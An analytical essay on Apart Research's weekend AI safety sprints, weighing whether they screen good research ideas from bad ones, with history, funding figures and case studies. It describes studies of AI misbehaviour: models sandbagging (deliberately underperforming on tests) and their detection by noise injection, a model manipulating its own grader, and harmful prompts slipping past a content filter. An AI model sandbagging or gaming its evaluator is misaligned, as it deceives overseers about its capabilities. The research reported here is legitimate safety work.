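# Weekend research sprints as a cheap test of AI safety ideas

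## What a weekend sprint is and why it might sort good ideas from bad

Apart Research is a nonprofit that works on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Since November 2022 it has run weekend research hackathons, which it calls sprints. Anyone may enter. Small teams try an idea for two or three days and submit a short report, and Apart gives a few of them longer support. In October 2026, its *About* page listed more than 50 sprints, 8,700 participants and 1,700 submitted projects.

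No mentor or funder could follow up that many projects in depth, so it is natural to treat the weekend as a first test. Screening means giving many ideas a quick, imperfect test and working further only on those that pass. It can produce false positives, which are poor ideas that look promising after the test, and missed ideas, which are good ones that people drop because they look unpromising. How well sprints screen ideas depends on how often each mistake happens.

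### From Friday evening to the awards

Each sprint has a topic, which Apart Research often chooses with partner organisations. In the listing for Apart's *AI Collusion Research Sprint* of 23 to 25 October 2026, the organisers asked participants to pick one open question about collusion between AI agents (programs that act on their own towards a goal), build an experiment on it and write up the findings. One question was how an auditor could tell coordination from coincidence.

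Organisers do much of the work before a sprint begins. Esben Kran, a co-founder of Apart, advises them to supply starter code so complete that a participant could produce a passable project by copying it and typing two commands. Kran reports that teams almost never hand this template back with just a new title. For some early sprints on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, Apart also prepared videos and runnable notebooks, some of them with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Apart tried several ways of finding teams for people who arrive alone. Having them brainstorm and share ideas before the event, then group themselves by idea, worked best. Matching people by background worked less well.

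Apart Research's timetable for a sprint in May 2024 gives a fair picture of how the weekend runs. An introduction and an expert's talk began at 7 pm Central European time on Friday, and the teams started work at 8:30 pm. Their deadline was 4 am on Monday, which gave them 55 and a half hours, though Apart usually describes the sprints as 48 hours long. Reviewers then began assessing the reports, and on Wednesday the teams gave short talks at an awards ceremony.

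Each team submits its work as a short report. At a sprint in June 2026, teams could build a tool, run an evaluation, analyse a policy or make some other research contribution, and then had to document their approach, results and implications in a PDF, according to the Bengaluru page of the *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "research MVP", after the software industry's "minimum viable product", for a short write-up with any code and data the project has. A panel of judges scores the reports.

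Most teams go no further. Apart invites some to rework their report into a polished post within about two weeks. The post also serves as an application to the Studio, a four-to-six-week stage that Apart introduced in late 2024. Fewer teams reach the Fellowship, which offers three to six months of supported part-time research aimed at a publishable paper. AI Safety México, which ran the Mexican edition of the June 2026 sprint, reported that one of its projects had reached the Fellowship.

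### Why two days and not one, or twenty

Kran argues that a weekend works better than a longer or shorter event. If a hackathon runs longer, people who have only the weekend free stay away, because they expect the main prize to go to somebody who can also work on weekdays. Kran also says that people who enter a three-week event put in much less time than they would in a single weekend. He calls this effect counter-intuitive but predictable, and grants that prizes could change it. One day is too short for an original project, and the few one-day events Apart has held never worked very well except for brainstorming. Kran bases these claims on his experience as an organiser who has watched many of these events, not on measurements.

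Kran also says that participants often discard what they tried on Saturday, reach Sunday morning with no working code or no idea at all, and still win the top prize. A winning report can therefore rest on one day's work. Under the May 2024 timetable, a team that settled on its idea at 11 am local time on Sunday had eight hours left in California and 17 in Berlin.

This also means that much of the sorting happens inside the teams, before any judge reads anything. A team can leave the ideas it abandoned on Saturday out of its report. If it does, nobody outside the team learns that those ideas failed or why, and the next team may well try them again.

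### What Apart claims for the sprints

Apart Research has changed how it describes the purpose of its sprints over the years. *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, a funding request it made in 2023, emphasized finding talent around the world and turning the best teams into researchers. In an application from around the end of that year, Apart described the sprints as "Research incubators" and "Career-changing" in the same list.

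By May 2025, Apart Research was putting more emphasis on ideas. It told donors that without Apart the field would lose "an efficient mechanism for exploring novel research directions at scale", and it described "horizon-scanning" for important topics and a Studio that would develop the best sprint ideas into research proposals (Apart Research, 2025). In November 2025 it returned the emphasis to people, writing that it used weekend hackathons "to filter for talent" and had built a funnel with "a wide entry and a narrow exit", although in the same appeal it also offered participants the chance to "test empirical ideas". On its 2026 website, Apart invites readers to "Test an idea through a Sprint" and to "Advance promising work through a Fellowship".

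These statements contain two claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The first is that a sprint sorts people by showing who can do research under pressure and deserves a mentor's time. The second is that it sorts ideas. A strong team can write an impressive report on a poor idea, and a judge who passes it has judged the team correctly but not the idea. A good idea can also fail because beginners worked on it. Apart distinguishes between the two claims in its own procedures. Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* states that the goal of writing a research proposal is to test one's fit as an AI safety researcher, and that reliable people may be invited to join another team even if Apart does not take their proposal forward. The instructions in Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*, by contrast, describe the weekend as "trying out your research idea".

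Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also argue that when many teams work independently on the same few problems, the spread of results gives some insight into which problems are tractable and where the field has blind spots. That is plausible, but somebody would have to compare all the attempts, including the failed ones.

None of these statements from Apart explicitly describes using a weekend to get rid of bad ideas. The closest is in the November 2025 appeal, where Apart calls "off-boarding" after a sprint a feature of the design. This means that participants leave the programme so that support can go to the people and projects with the most potential. The argument that a sprint is a way to rule out poor ideas with few resources has to be pieced together from other people's writing about research.

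### The case for testing fast

In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2018) recommends starting with whatever yields the most information per unit of time, or more generally reducing uncertainty as fast as possible. When every part of a project must succeed, a researcher who is tempted to start with the easy parts may later find that the hard part is impossible. The whole plan then needs rethinking, and the work on the easy parts is wasted. Steinhardt credits his approach, along with other changes, with taking him from a year of little progress to finishing a project every four months.

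Suppose one part of a project takes 12 hours and succeeds 90% of the time, while another takes 2 hours and succeeds 65% of the time. Starting with the short part saves 0.35 × 12 = 4.2 hours on average, because the researcher can skip the long part if the short one fails. Starting with the long part saves 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 hours. Steinhardt's second measure assumes that a failure can become apparent at any moment during the work. A task with success probability q and length t then has a failure rate of ln(1/q)/t, or about 0.22 per hour for the short part and 0.009 for the long one. The short part comes first by both measures. The measures can disagree in closer cases, and Steinhardt admits that in practice nobody can estimate such numbers well.

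An even better approach is de-risking, Steinhardt's term for finding out with little effort whether each part of a project is feasible before carrying out any of them. Somebody who needs a large dataset can first download a few thousand examples and look through them by hand. A sprint can be seen as a way to de-risk many projects at once, by spending a weekend on them before anyone commits months. Steinhardt writes about a single researcher choosing what to do next, so the extension to sprints is not his.

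In *Velocity in Research*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein makes a related case. He says he will be thrilled with a student who tries a great many ideas in a week and sees them all fail, because the student has high velocity despite making little progress. His method is to settle on one question, decide what is core to answering it, and fake or simplify the rest. For example, his group suspected that starter tasks of about an hour could show whether online workers had the skills they advertised. To test this, they wrote a few tasks by hand for a small number of fields, posted them as jobs, and judged the results themselves, leaving the question of whether the method would scale for later.

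A sprint imposes this discipline on a team, since 55 hours leave little time for anything peripheral. But Bernstein's advice also gives reasons not to drop projects after a weekend. He says nearly every project has a "swamp", a long stretch in which nothing works. He calls the habit of giving up after a week in the swamp the "fatal flaw fallacy", and a weekend is even shorter. He tells his students that the next project will have a swamp too. His group does shelve ideas, and it dropped one for richer social media feeds, for the time being, after designers' mock-ups left the group unexcited. But he argues mainly for trying many approaches quickly within a project.

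### The arithmetic of screening

How much a cheap test can achieve depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of good ideas among those that enter, s the chance that a good idea passes, and f the chance that a poor one passes. Then

share of good ideas among those that pass = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

In this example, 20 of 200 ideas are good. The pass rates below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

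| Stage | Good ideas | Poor ideas | Total | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the sprint | 20 | 180 | 200 | 10% |
| After the weekend (s = 0.6, f = 0.2) | 12 | 36 | 48 | 25% |
| After a second stage (s = 0.75, f = 0.25) | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |

In this example, the weekend sprint selects good ideas better than chance. Of the 48 ideas that pass, 12 are good, compared with about five if 48 of the 200 were picked at random. But three in four of the ideas that pass are still poor, so a team that treats passing as proof of a good idea will usually be wrong. Eight of the 20 good ideas are lost in the first round and three more in the second, which is over half.

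The improvement depends on the ratio of s to f. Each stage multiplies the odds that an idea is good by that ratio. It is 3 in both rows, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3 after the first stage and to 1:1 after the second. If s equals f, the ratio is 1, so the formula reduces to p and the test doesn't separate good ideas from bad. With both rates at 0.3, for example, 60 ideas pass and six of them are good. Apart would have fewer projects to look after, but only a tenth of them would be good, the same share as at the start. This would happen if judges responded only to good writing, and good and poor ideas were equally well written up.

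Real screening is harder than the table suggests, for two reasons. The second row of pass rates assumes that the later stage catches errors the first one missed, but if both stages reward the same qualities, poor ideas that pass the first will tend to pass the second. Places are also limited. In November 2025 Apart Research said it was operating at capacity and could not support all its qualified applicants. Good ideas dropped for lack of places also count as missed, and better judging would not prevent this.

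### Which ideas a weekend can test

The main objection is that a failed attempt is weak evidence against an idea. One commenter raised this in an online discussion of advice for alignment research, the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. The commenter argued that abstract ideas about neural networks are hard, perhaps impossible, to refute by experiment, and that failing to get one idea to work teaches little about others. On this view, researchers are looking for one deep insight that generalises, and they should try many distinct approaches to find it. In the formula, s may be low because good ideas often fail in their first implementation.

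Steinhardt concedes much of this. Someone who says "I tried X and it didn't work", he writes, may have tried 0.1% of the ways to implement X. Three linked steps with ten options each make 1,000 combinations, and a team can try only a handful in a weekend. He recommends asking why the attempt failed and looking for an argument that rules out the whole approach. A team could do that in a sprint, but going by Kran's description of Saturday, teams mostly move on to the next idea.

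The reply in the same discussion was that research on language models moves so fast that it has far more easy work left than almost any other field. A researcher who is stuck has probably used up the easy results on that problem and should usually look for them elsewhere. This is a decent reason to leave an idea after a weekend, but it doesn't show whether the idea was good. If easier work is probably close by, little is lost by missing a good idea. The argument also holds only while the easy work lasts, and Apart Research listed "diminishing returns on novelty" among the risks to its hackathons in 2025.

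AI coding agents may change s and f again. Another commenter pointed out that anyone with an agent can now run a string of experiments quickly, and that the hard part is keeping a clear direction and understanding the results. If so, a team can give one idea several fair attempts in a weekend, which should raise s. It can also produce a finished-looking report on a poor idea with less effort, which would raise f.

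Weekend sprints best suit ideas that a small experiment with existing models or software can settle. One track of the April 2026 biosecurity sprint invited teams to benchmark open-source programs that screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The programs already exist, testing them needs no laboratory, and a dangerous sequence that they fail to flag is a real finding however quickly a team found it. Success is more informative than failure in such cases, because one working example shows that something is possible, while a team that finds no flaw may just have run out of time. Judges can still only give an opinion on whether even a clearly successful result matters.

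Fifty-five hours is too short to fairly test a new way of training large models from scratch, an idea that can only be tested by following people for months, or a theory whose value lies in how far it generalises. A team can at most try a simple case. Policy analysis, which the June 2026 sprint accepted, often involves no experiment, so the judges' opinion is the only test. The organisers also exclude some ideas on purpose. For the biosecurity sprint, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues rejected proposed tracks that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures, because of what the results might make possible.

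## 2022 and 2023: the first sprints, their results and the first funders' doubts

Apart Research held its first hackathon over a weekend starting on 30 September 2022, though its funding applications date the series from November. *Black Box Investigations Research Hackathon*, the announcement, invited people to study language models the way a psychologist studies people, by putting questions to them and examining the answers. It already called the event an "Alignment Jam", Apart's name for its early sprints. In one funding application, Apart counted 19 sprints since November 2022, 17 of them in 2023. The other two match the sprints it held on interpretability in November 2022 and on testing AI systems that December, so the first event seems to be missing from the totals.

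The organisers presented that weekend as a trial of the format. They wanted to know, among other things, whether hackathons could provide "real research results and ideas", and planned to repeat the event on other topics if it went well.

### What 44 hours produced

Esben Kran published the outcome on 10 October 2022 in *Results from the language model hackathon*. Of the 29 people who signed up, 15 took part. They had 44 hours and submitted seven projects.

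In one of these, Laura Paulsen tested whether the wording of a question changes a language model's ethical answers. Each question took the form "It is okay to {action}, isn't it?" or "It is not okay to {action}, is it?", and the action was either ethical or unethical. Paulsen asked the questions with and without a standard introduction containing sample questions and answers, taken from OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models. This made eight conditions, and Paulsen labelled the answers "yes", "no" or "unknown".

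The design is sound because a model with a settled view of an action should give the same verdict in both forms. If the verdict changes while the action and the introductory text stay the same, the wording caused the change. Paulsen found that the wording strongly influenced whether the model treated an action as acceptable. The introductory text led to more "unknown" answers, which Kran attributed to its use of detailed sample answers rather than a plain yes or no.

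This is about as much as one person can settle in a weekend with only an existing model and a list of actions. "Yes" in reply to "It is not okay to steal, is it?" can mean "yes, you're right" or "yes, it is", so some of the effect could come from grammar unless the labels allowed for this. Someone would also have to repeat the test on other models to learn whether the effect is general.

Other reports from the same weekend had similar strengths and gaps. A team of four sent 123 harmful requests to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and rated 115 of the answers dangerous. OpenAI's warning system flagged only 22. This showed that the system missed a lot, but the team had not written the requests systematically, so it could not say what triggered a warning. Another team added the known prompt "Let's think step by step" to a task on which language models did badly, and accuracy rose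 from 35% to 81%. A reader of *Results from the language model hackathon* called this a cool demonstration but wanted more experiments before calling it surprising, such as testing whether a random string of text would have worked as well. That check is easy to run and could have changed how to interpret the result.

### From a weekend program to Neuron to Graph

The interpretability sprint of 11 to 13 November 2022 was much bigger. According to *Results from the interpretability hackathon*, 147 people signed up and about 70 submitted 25 reports between them. Participants rated one another's projects on five criteria, and Neel Nanda and Kran chose the winners.

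One winner was Alex Foote, who entered alone. A neuron in a language model produces a number, its activation, for each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To work out what a neuron responds to, researchers often read the passages on which its activation is highest and look for a common theme. This is slow because most of each passage is irrelevant. Foote's program cut a passage down to its core sentence, then removed words for as long as the activation stayed similar. It then used BERT, a model that fills in missing words, to swap the remaining words for likely alternatives, and measured the activation again. Removing the full stop and bracket from the start of a piece of markup for a figure in a journal article reduced one neuron's activation from 2.90 to 0.04. In two case studies, Foote identified behaviour that was not obvious from the original passages.

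Nanda called it "a really awesome project" but pointed out a mistake. The model reads from left to right, so a neuron's activation at one word cannot depend on later words, and trimming or changing them was meaningless. He still offered to discuss turning the program into a proper tool, although a judge who treated the report as a finished paper might have marked it down heavily. He was similarly lenient with a team that had looked for human concepts inside a network trained to play Connect Four. He wrote that they didn't seem to have made much progress, but gave them "strong points for an original and promising idea". Judging projects by their promise should rescue some good ideas that went badly over the weekend, though it probably also lets through more poor ideas that sound good.

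Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, published a first version of the developed method, Neuron to Graph, in April 2023. It discards the text after the key token, as Nanda's correction required. A fuller paper followed in May. There, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, described four steps:

1. Find the token with the highest activation. Add the tokens before it one at a time until the activation reaches at least half its value in the full passage.
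2. Replace each token in this shortened text with a blank and calculate 1 − (activation with the blank ÷ original activation). A score near 1 means that the neuron needs that token.
3. Swap the important tokens for likely alternatives, and keep the new texts on which the activation is still at least half as high.
4. Combine the results into a branching graph of the tokens that activate the neuron and the context each of them needs.

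Foote had a rough form of the first and third steps by the end of the weekend. The main addition was the graph, which can predict where the neuron will fire in new text, so researchers can score a description of the neuron instead of trusting their own reading of it. Foote and colleagues built graphs for all 18,432 neurons they were studying in a six-layer model, which took about 48 hours on one graphics processor. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted firings that are real with the share of real firings that the graph predicts. In the first layer, the graphs averaged 0.68, compared with 0.53 for a simple list of tokens that had activated the neuron before and 0.17 for a list that also required the same five preceding tokens. In the last layer, the graphs averaged 0.37, and the two lists averaged 0.27 and 0.28.

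The method beat both simple alternatives but described the deeper neurons poorly, and the researchers expected this problem to grow in larger models. They had also chosen a model whose design makes its neurons easier to interpret, and tested the graphs only on passages that activate each neuron strongly. The weekend showed that the idea was worth pursuing, but it took about six more months to find out how far the method worked.

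The project's success is weaker evidence that the judges could pick good ideas than it seems, because Nanda and Kran, who chose the winners, then co-authored both papers and so contributed to that success. The first known reuse of the method was not independent either. Foote helped build it into *DeepDecipher* (2023), a tool for inspecting neurons, which Apart Research listed among its own fellows' publications.

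Another result from November 2022 needed less follow-up. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, who later became Apart's co-director, and two teammates examined ROME, a technique for changing single facts in a language model. After they changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome, the model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The benchmark for catching such side effects had missed this, and the team proposed a stricter one. A single example was enough to show that the benchmark could miss side effects, but not how often they occur.

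### The multi-agent sprint of 2023

Around 1 October 2023 Apart ran a sprint with the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI systems. The foundation was preparing a long report on the risks of many AI agents interacting and needed examples. Participants could become co-authors of the report if their demonstrations of failures fitted into it, according to *Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon Hub at EPFL*, Lausanne AI Alignment's page for one of the local events. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, was due to open the event and discuss projects with teams on both days.

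This gave teams a clear target and a reader who wanted the results. It also rewarded them for finding failures, so a team whose agents behaved well had little to submit.

More than 150 people signed up, and teams submitted 21 reports. Apart Research credited the sprint with two workshop papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and two contributions to the foundation's report. At least 17 of the 21 projects therefore led to neither, and Apart did not say whether those ideas had failed or had nobody to continue them. In the feedback that Apart quoted, Hammond praised the organisation, the turnout and the participants' enjoyment, but did not comment on the quality of the research.

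In February 2025, Hammond, Chan and colleagues published the foundation's report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. It says the case studies were "partially generated" at the hackathon and thanks the participants, but it doesn't identify which of the 13 began there. Three contain new experiments. In the first, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, then had them make way for an ambulance. The pair blocked it in 31 of 40 simulations, while untrained copies did so in 2 of 40. Hammond and colleagues described this as a simple experiment that might not reflect real driving. In the second, news articles lost factual accuracy as a language model repeatedly rewrote them. In the third, a model exposed to text about tricks for manipulating other models sometimes used one on the model scoring its work. The report used these examples to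 make risks concrete, but they don't measure how likely or serious those risks are.

One project from the sprint led to two papers. A team of four had language-model agents choose actions in simulated conflicts between countries, with options up to a full invasion. The team published the work later that year as a NeurIPS workshop paper, *Assessing Risks of Using Autonomous Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Planning* (Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues). They found that the agents occasionally took aggressive or provocative actions even in neutral settings, in patterns that were hard to predict. In June 2024, with two more authors, they presented an expanded version, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), at a conference on fairness and accountability. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) also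 issued a policy brief on the subject that urged caution. Neither Kran nor Hoelscher-Obermaier is an author of the expanded paper, so it is better evidence of outside interest than Neuron to Graph is.

### Totals and surveys

In mid-2023 Apart Research asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects and discuss them in public. The money would pay for five more hackathons, including a project manager for six months. Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, had already supported Apart in December 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)*. Apart's totals grew as follows between that application and its next one, around the end of 2023.

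| | Mid-2023 | Next application |
|---|---|---|
| Sprints | 13 | 19 |
| Participants | over 900 | 1,248 |
| Projects | 168 | 209 |

If Apart counted the same way both times, the six additional sprints produced 41 projects, about seven each, compared with 13 each for the earlier sprints. The multi-agent sprint produced 21 of the 41, so the other five averaged about four each.

Apart also surveyed participants. After the first hackathon, they reported an average increase of 12.5% in their chance of working on alignment. After the November 2022 sprint, 28 people put their chance of working on interpretability at 60%, up from 52.5%. In its mid-2023 application, Apart reported a 9.15% rise in the chance of an AI safety career, and in the next application it gave the figure as 9.15 percentage points. The average likelihood of recommending the event changed from 8.7 to 8.6 out of 10 between the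 two applications, so the career figure may have been carried over from the earlier one. Apart also reported that 80% of participants considered the sprint at least twice as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time.

People who give up a weekend for AI safety research are likely to be well disposed towards it already. Those who answered in November 2022 put their chance of working on interpretability above one half even before the sprint. Apart had no comparison group, so a good online course or a weekend of reading might have raised enthusiasm too. It gave neither the number of replies nor the response rate for the 9.15 and 80% figures. In November 2022, 28 people replied and about 70 had submitted a project. If satisfied participants were more likely to answer, the averages are too high. A person's estimate of their chance of changing career, given soon after an enjoyable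 event, may not last.

A donor, Yashvardhan Sharma, suggested following participants' careers over time. Kran replied that some had gone on to jobs at Apart, Oxford and ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models. But he wrote that Apart had lacked the capacity to track everyone, so this was "not comprehensive data at all". Even complete career data would be of little help in judging whether sprints separate good ideas from bad ones.

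### The donors' doubts about quality

When Renan Araujo gave money on Manifund, he said he valued the sprints mainly as a way of finding talent. In April 2023 he had run an AI governance hackathon with Apart for about 30 people, as part of his work for Condor Camp, a programme for Brazilian university students. One former Condor Camp participant led a team there, won an honorary prize and used the project to get into a research fellowship. Araujo was less sure about the quality of the output, and thought it might be a mistake to focus on publishing it if the quality was not that high. But he also thought that conferences and journals would give the teams outside feedback, and that the prospect of publication would motivate them. He asked people with more technical expertise to assess the work.

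Kran directed readers to the projects. He said the judges had "generally been pleasantly surprised at the quality" given how short the hackathons were. He also argued that people underrated academic publishing as a way to develop research, because it imposes deadlines and requires a finished product.

The judges' reaction doesn't answer Araujo's question, because a report can be surprisingly good for 48 hours' work and still not be worth publishing. Peer review is a stronger test, but teams submitted only a few of the 168 projects to a conference, usually after further work with mentors, so it is little guide to the quality of the typical project. The other donors' comments didn't include the technical assessment Araujo had asked for. Sharma wrote that he was mostly deferring to Araujo's testimonial, and Anton Makiievskyi wrote that he had heard great things about Kran.

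Apart Research raised a related concern itself when it listed a lack of "research taste", the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing, among the ways its work could fail. Newcomers who lacked it might "spend too much time on fruitless research", and if Apart lacked it, whole events could concentrate on unimportant or even harmful topics. Apart's remedy for newcomers was regular discussion with mentors and collaborators. This mostly helps teams that go on to the Fellowship, where a poor idea can take up months. A team that stops after the sprint loses only a weekend, but it may leave without learning whether its idea was any good.

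### Would it have happened anyway?

When Apart applied again, a reviewer on Manifund asked whether the application was exaggerated and whether funding individual researchers directly might be more efficient. The reviewer thought the biggest question might be how anyone could know whether someone who took part in a sprint or the Fellowship and later got a research position at Oxford would have found something equally impressive without Apart.

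Apart Research answered that its numbers were correct and that the sprints found talented people whom other funders would overlook. On the last question, it argued that a peer-reviewed paper, especially as first author, is often critical to a research career, and that the people it supports are less likely to turn a hackathon project into such a paper alone. To support the first claim, it cited fellows who had spent most of their job interviews discussing their Apart project. It conceded that evidence for the second was "harder to come by", though fellows believed they could not have achieved a similar output without its help.

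Only the second part matters for the reviewer's question. The fellows know how much help they received, but they can only guess what they would have done without it, and they have reason to be generous to an organisation that helped them for free. Apart's answer is also mostly about the Fellowship. Even if the Fellowship was decisive for someone's career, the weekend sprint before it might have done no more than a written application could have.

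The same problem applies to ideas. By the time Neuron to Graph appeared in full, another group had already used GPT-4 to write explanations of neurons automatically. Foote and colleagues argued that graphs are easier to search and compare than written explanations, so their method did add something, but some of the benefit would probably have arrived without the sprint.

Apart could have tested its effect on people by comparing how many papers and research jobs teams had a year or two after narrowly getting into the Fellowship or narrowly missing it. Apart had 24 fellows by the end of 2023, so this comparison could have detected only a very large difference.

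## 2024 and 2025: adding stages between the weekend and the paper

In 2023 the Fellowship was Apart's only stage after a sprint, so a poor idea that got past the judges could take up months of a team's time. Over the next two years, Apart tried smaller stages.

### Code Red

METR, an evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, wanted tasks that would test whether AI agents could copy themselves or carry out AI research. One suggested task was to watch a seller's website and send a notification when graphics processors came back into stock. For the Code Red sprint of 22 to 24 March 2024, Apart Research offered participants METR's prizes for work at three levels of completeness.

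| Step | Expected work | Prize if the quality was high |
|---|---|---|
| An idea for a task | – | $20 |
| A specification, with the prompt and a description of what the test-taker can use | 2–6 hours | $200 |
| A working task, after a person has completed it with the same materials | 6–12 hours, plus quality checks | Three times a professional's pay for doing the task, plus a bonus |

METR had already asked for ideas, specifications and tested tasks in an earlier bounty. By using the same steps again, it could turn down a weak idea before anyone spent a day building it. A task that takes a software engineer ten hours could earn up to $4,500.

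Test tasks are also easier to judge than research ideas. METR wanted tasks that would take a professional more than two hours and had no bugs or loopholes. A tester can check much of that by working through the task, but there is no similar test of whether a research question is worth asking. Apart Research later said its work with METR had produced "hundreds of Tasks", but did not say how many worked or how many METR used.

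After the sprint, Sami Jawhar, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, joined METR's technical staff, largely because of the event, according to Apart. This is evidence that sprints can find able people. Jawhar then contributed to a project in Apart's lab that earned a talk in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The project was apparently DarkBench, a benchmark for manipulative design in chatbots. Apart describes it as lab work and does not trace the idea to a sprint, so it is not evidence that sprints can identify good ideas.

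### What the Studio adds

Apart introduced the Studio in late 2024 to make the path from sprint to paper more efficient. According to *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, Apart's 2026 page about its fellowships, the top 5 to 20% of sprint projects are usually invited to the Studio, and about 40% of Studio participants go on to the Fellowship. If whole teams move on together, between 2% and 8% of projects reach the Fellowship. Apart keeps this share small deliberately, and points out that people who leave early still have their report and some research experience.

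Teams write a post to get into the Studio, and Apart Research asks for a meaningful improvement on the sprint report. It asks teams to find the most similar earlier work, explain why nobody has already done their project, run more samples and estimate their uncertainty.

More samples can expose a lucky result, and a literature search can show that the idea is old, which a team may not have had time to discover over the weekend. But Apart also warns teams against trying to improve their method at this point, because they are likely to take on too much. A mistake in the method can therefore survive into the next stage unless a reader catches it, as Neel Nanda did with Alex Foote's neuron program in 2022. Apart also uses the post to gauge how clearly people write. Clear writing probably helped them with the sprint judges too, so to that extent the Studio will repeat the judges' errors.

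### Noise injection, from a weekend to an outside test

In June 2024 Apart held a sprint on deceptive AI with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The 189 participants produced 21 entries. Cam Tice, a recent biology graduate, and four teammates worked on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A developer misled by sandbagging may release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

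The team reasoned that failing on purpose is more complicated than answering, so random damage should disrupt it first. They added increasing amounts of noise to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and measured its accuracy at each level. A normal model gets worse as noise increases, but the sandbagging models improved just before the noise reached the level at which a normal model loses the ability. Apart reports this pattern in two fairly small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi 3 small, in its write-up of the sprint, which appears together with the team's later comment, *An update on Sandbagging Detection through Model Degradation*.

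In those first experiments, the team prompted the models to do badly. The team later reported that the technique also worked on models trained to underperform. The technique could not yet restore their full performance, so the team was developing it as a warning sign. One commenter doubted that the weights were the right place for the noise, since the result might depend on the kind of noise and where the team added it.

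Tice, Kreer and colleagues presented a longer version, *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. Three more authors had joined, including Teun van der Weij, who had already published on sandbagging, and Jacob Haimes of Apart. A further version, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reached the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, about a year and a half after the sprint. By then the researchers described the pattern as a reliable signal across different kinds of model. In one setting, noise restored the full performance of Mistral Large, a 120-billion-parameter model that had been underperforming without being told to.

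In December 2025, researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got a weaker result in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team trained five models, two of them sandbaggers, and a second team tried to identify those two. The second team didn't use noise during the game. The researchers tried noise afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbaggers, so the test was easier than a real audit.

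Taylor and colleagues divided a model's best accuracy at any noise level by its accuracy without noise, so a ratio of 1 means no improvement. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. At those averages, a score of 40% would rise to about 44% on the sandbagged tasks and 42% on the others. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but not consistent. Noise also often helped models that weren't sandbagging, and the team judged the method unreliable. Training a model on one correct answer worked much better and restored the full performance of both sandbagging models.

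The institute's team used a different form of noise, and both of its sandbaggers came from the same original model, so this was not an exact repeat. But the team reported that accuracy roughly doubled in models whose prompts told them to sandbag, the case the sprint team had tested. This supports the weekend result, but the broader claim that followed is in doubt.

The sprint judges chose well if they wanted a small experiment worth following up. The project was a false positive only if they thought they were choosing a dependable detector, which it wasn't. Acceptance at a leading conference hadn't established whether the detector was dependable either.

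### Why 22 papers from 485 reports is not a success rate

Apart published totals during its fundraising campaign of spring 2025 and again in November.

| | Spring 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sprints | 42 | 45 |
| Participants | over 3,500 | over 5,000 |
| People supported in the Studio since December 2024 | 40 | 45 |
| Fellows | 105 | 105 |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 22 | 22 |
| Placements | 26 | 30 |

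In November Apart Research also counted 485 sprint reports. The 22 and the 485 don't cover the same set of projects, so their ratio, about 4.5%, is not the success rate of weekend projects.

The 4.5% figure could be too high, because some of the 22 papers may not have begun at a sprint, as DarkBench apparently did not, and because one sprint project can produce two papers, as happened with the 2023 study of simulated conflicts between countries. It could also be too low, because many of the 485 reports were too recent in November 2025 to have become papers. Papers take time, and only 10 of Apart's 24 fellows had finished their research by the end of 2023. The total of 22 also looks out of date. Apart's November 2025 appeal listed one paper in the main NeurIPS conference and four in its workshops since June, yet early in 2026 Apart was still giving 22 as its total, after 55 events.

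A low figure is partly deliberate. If only 2 to 8% of projects reach the Fellowship, 485 reports would produce between 10 and 39 Fellowship projects, no matter how many of the ideas were good.

*Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (McIntosh and Hardin, 2021) examined 11,889 projects from ordinary student hackathons in the United States and found that only 7% had any code activity six months later. One small edit counted as activity, which is a far lower bar than a peer-reviewed paper. *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb, 2020) found that winning was associated with continued work in the short term, but that the team's range of skills and its intention to expand the project mattered more in the long term. If the same is true of AI safety sprints, many projects with good ideas will stop because of who was on the team. The Studio and the Fellowship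 should help with that, but only for the teams that Apart selects.

### What the stages cost, and who pays

In November 2025, Apart Research put the cost of a sprint at about $12,500, a place in the Studio at $1,000 and a place in the Fellowship at $5,000. We can use these prices to estimate the cost of the invented example, assuming five sprints and teams of three. In that example, 20 of the 200 ideas are good, 48 of the 200 pass the weekend, and 18 of those pass the next stage.

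| Stage | Teams | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprints | 200 | 5 × $12,500 | $62,500 |
| Studio | 48 | 48 × 3 × $1,000 | $144,000 |
| Fellowship | 18 | 18 × 3 × $5,000 | $270,000 |
| Total | | | $476,500 |

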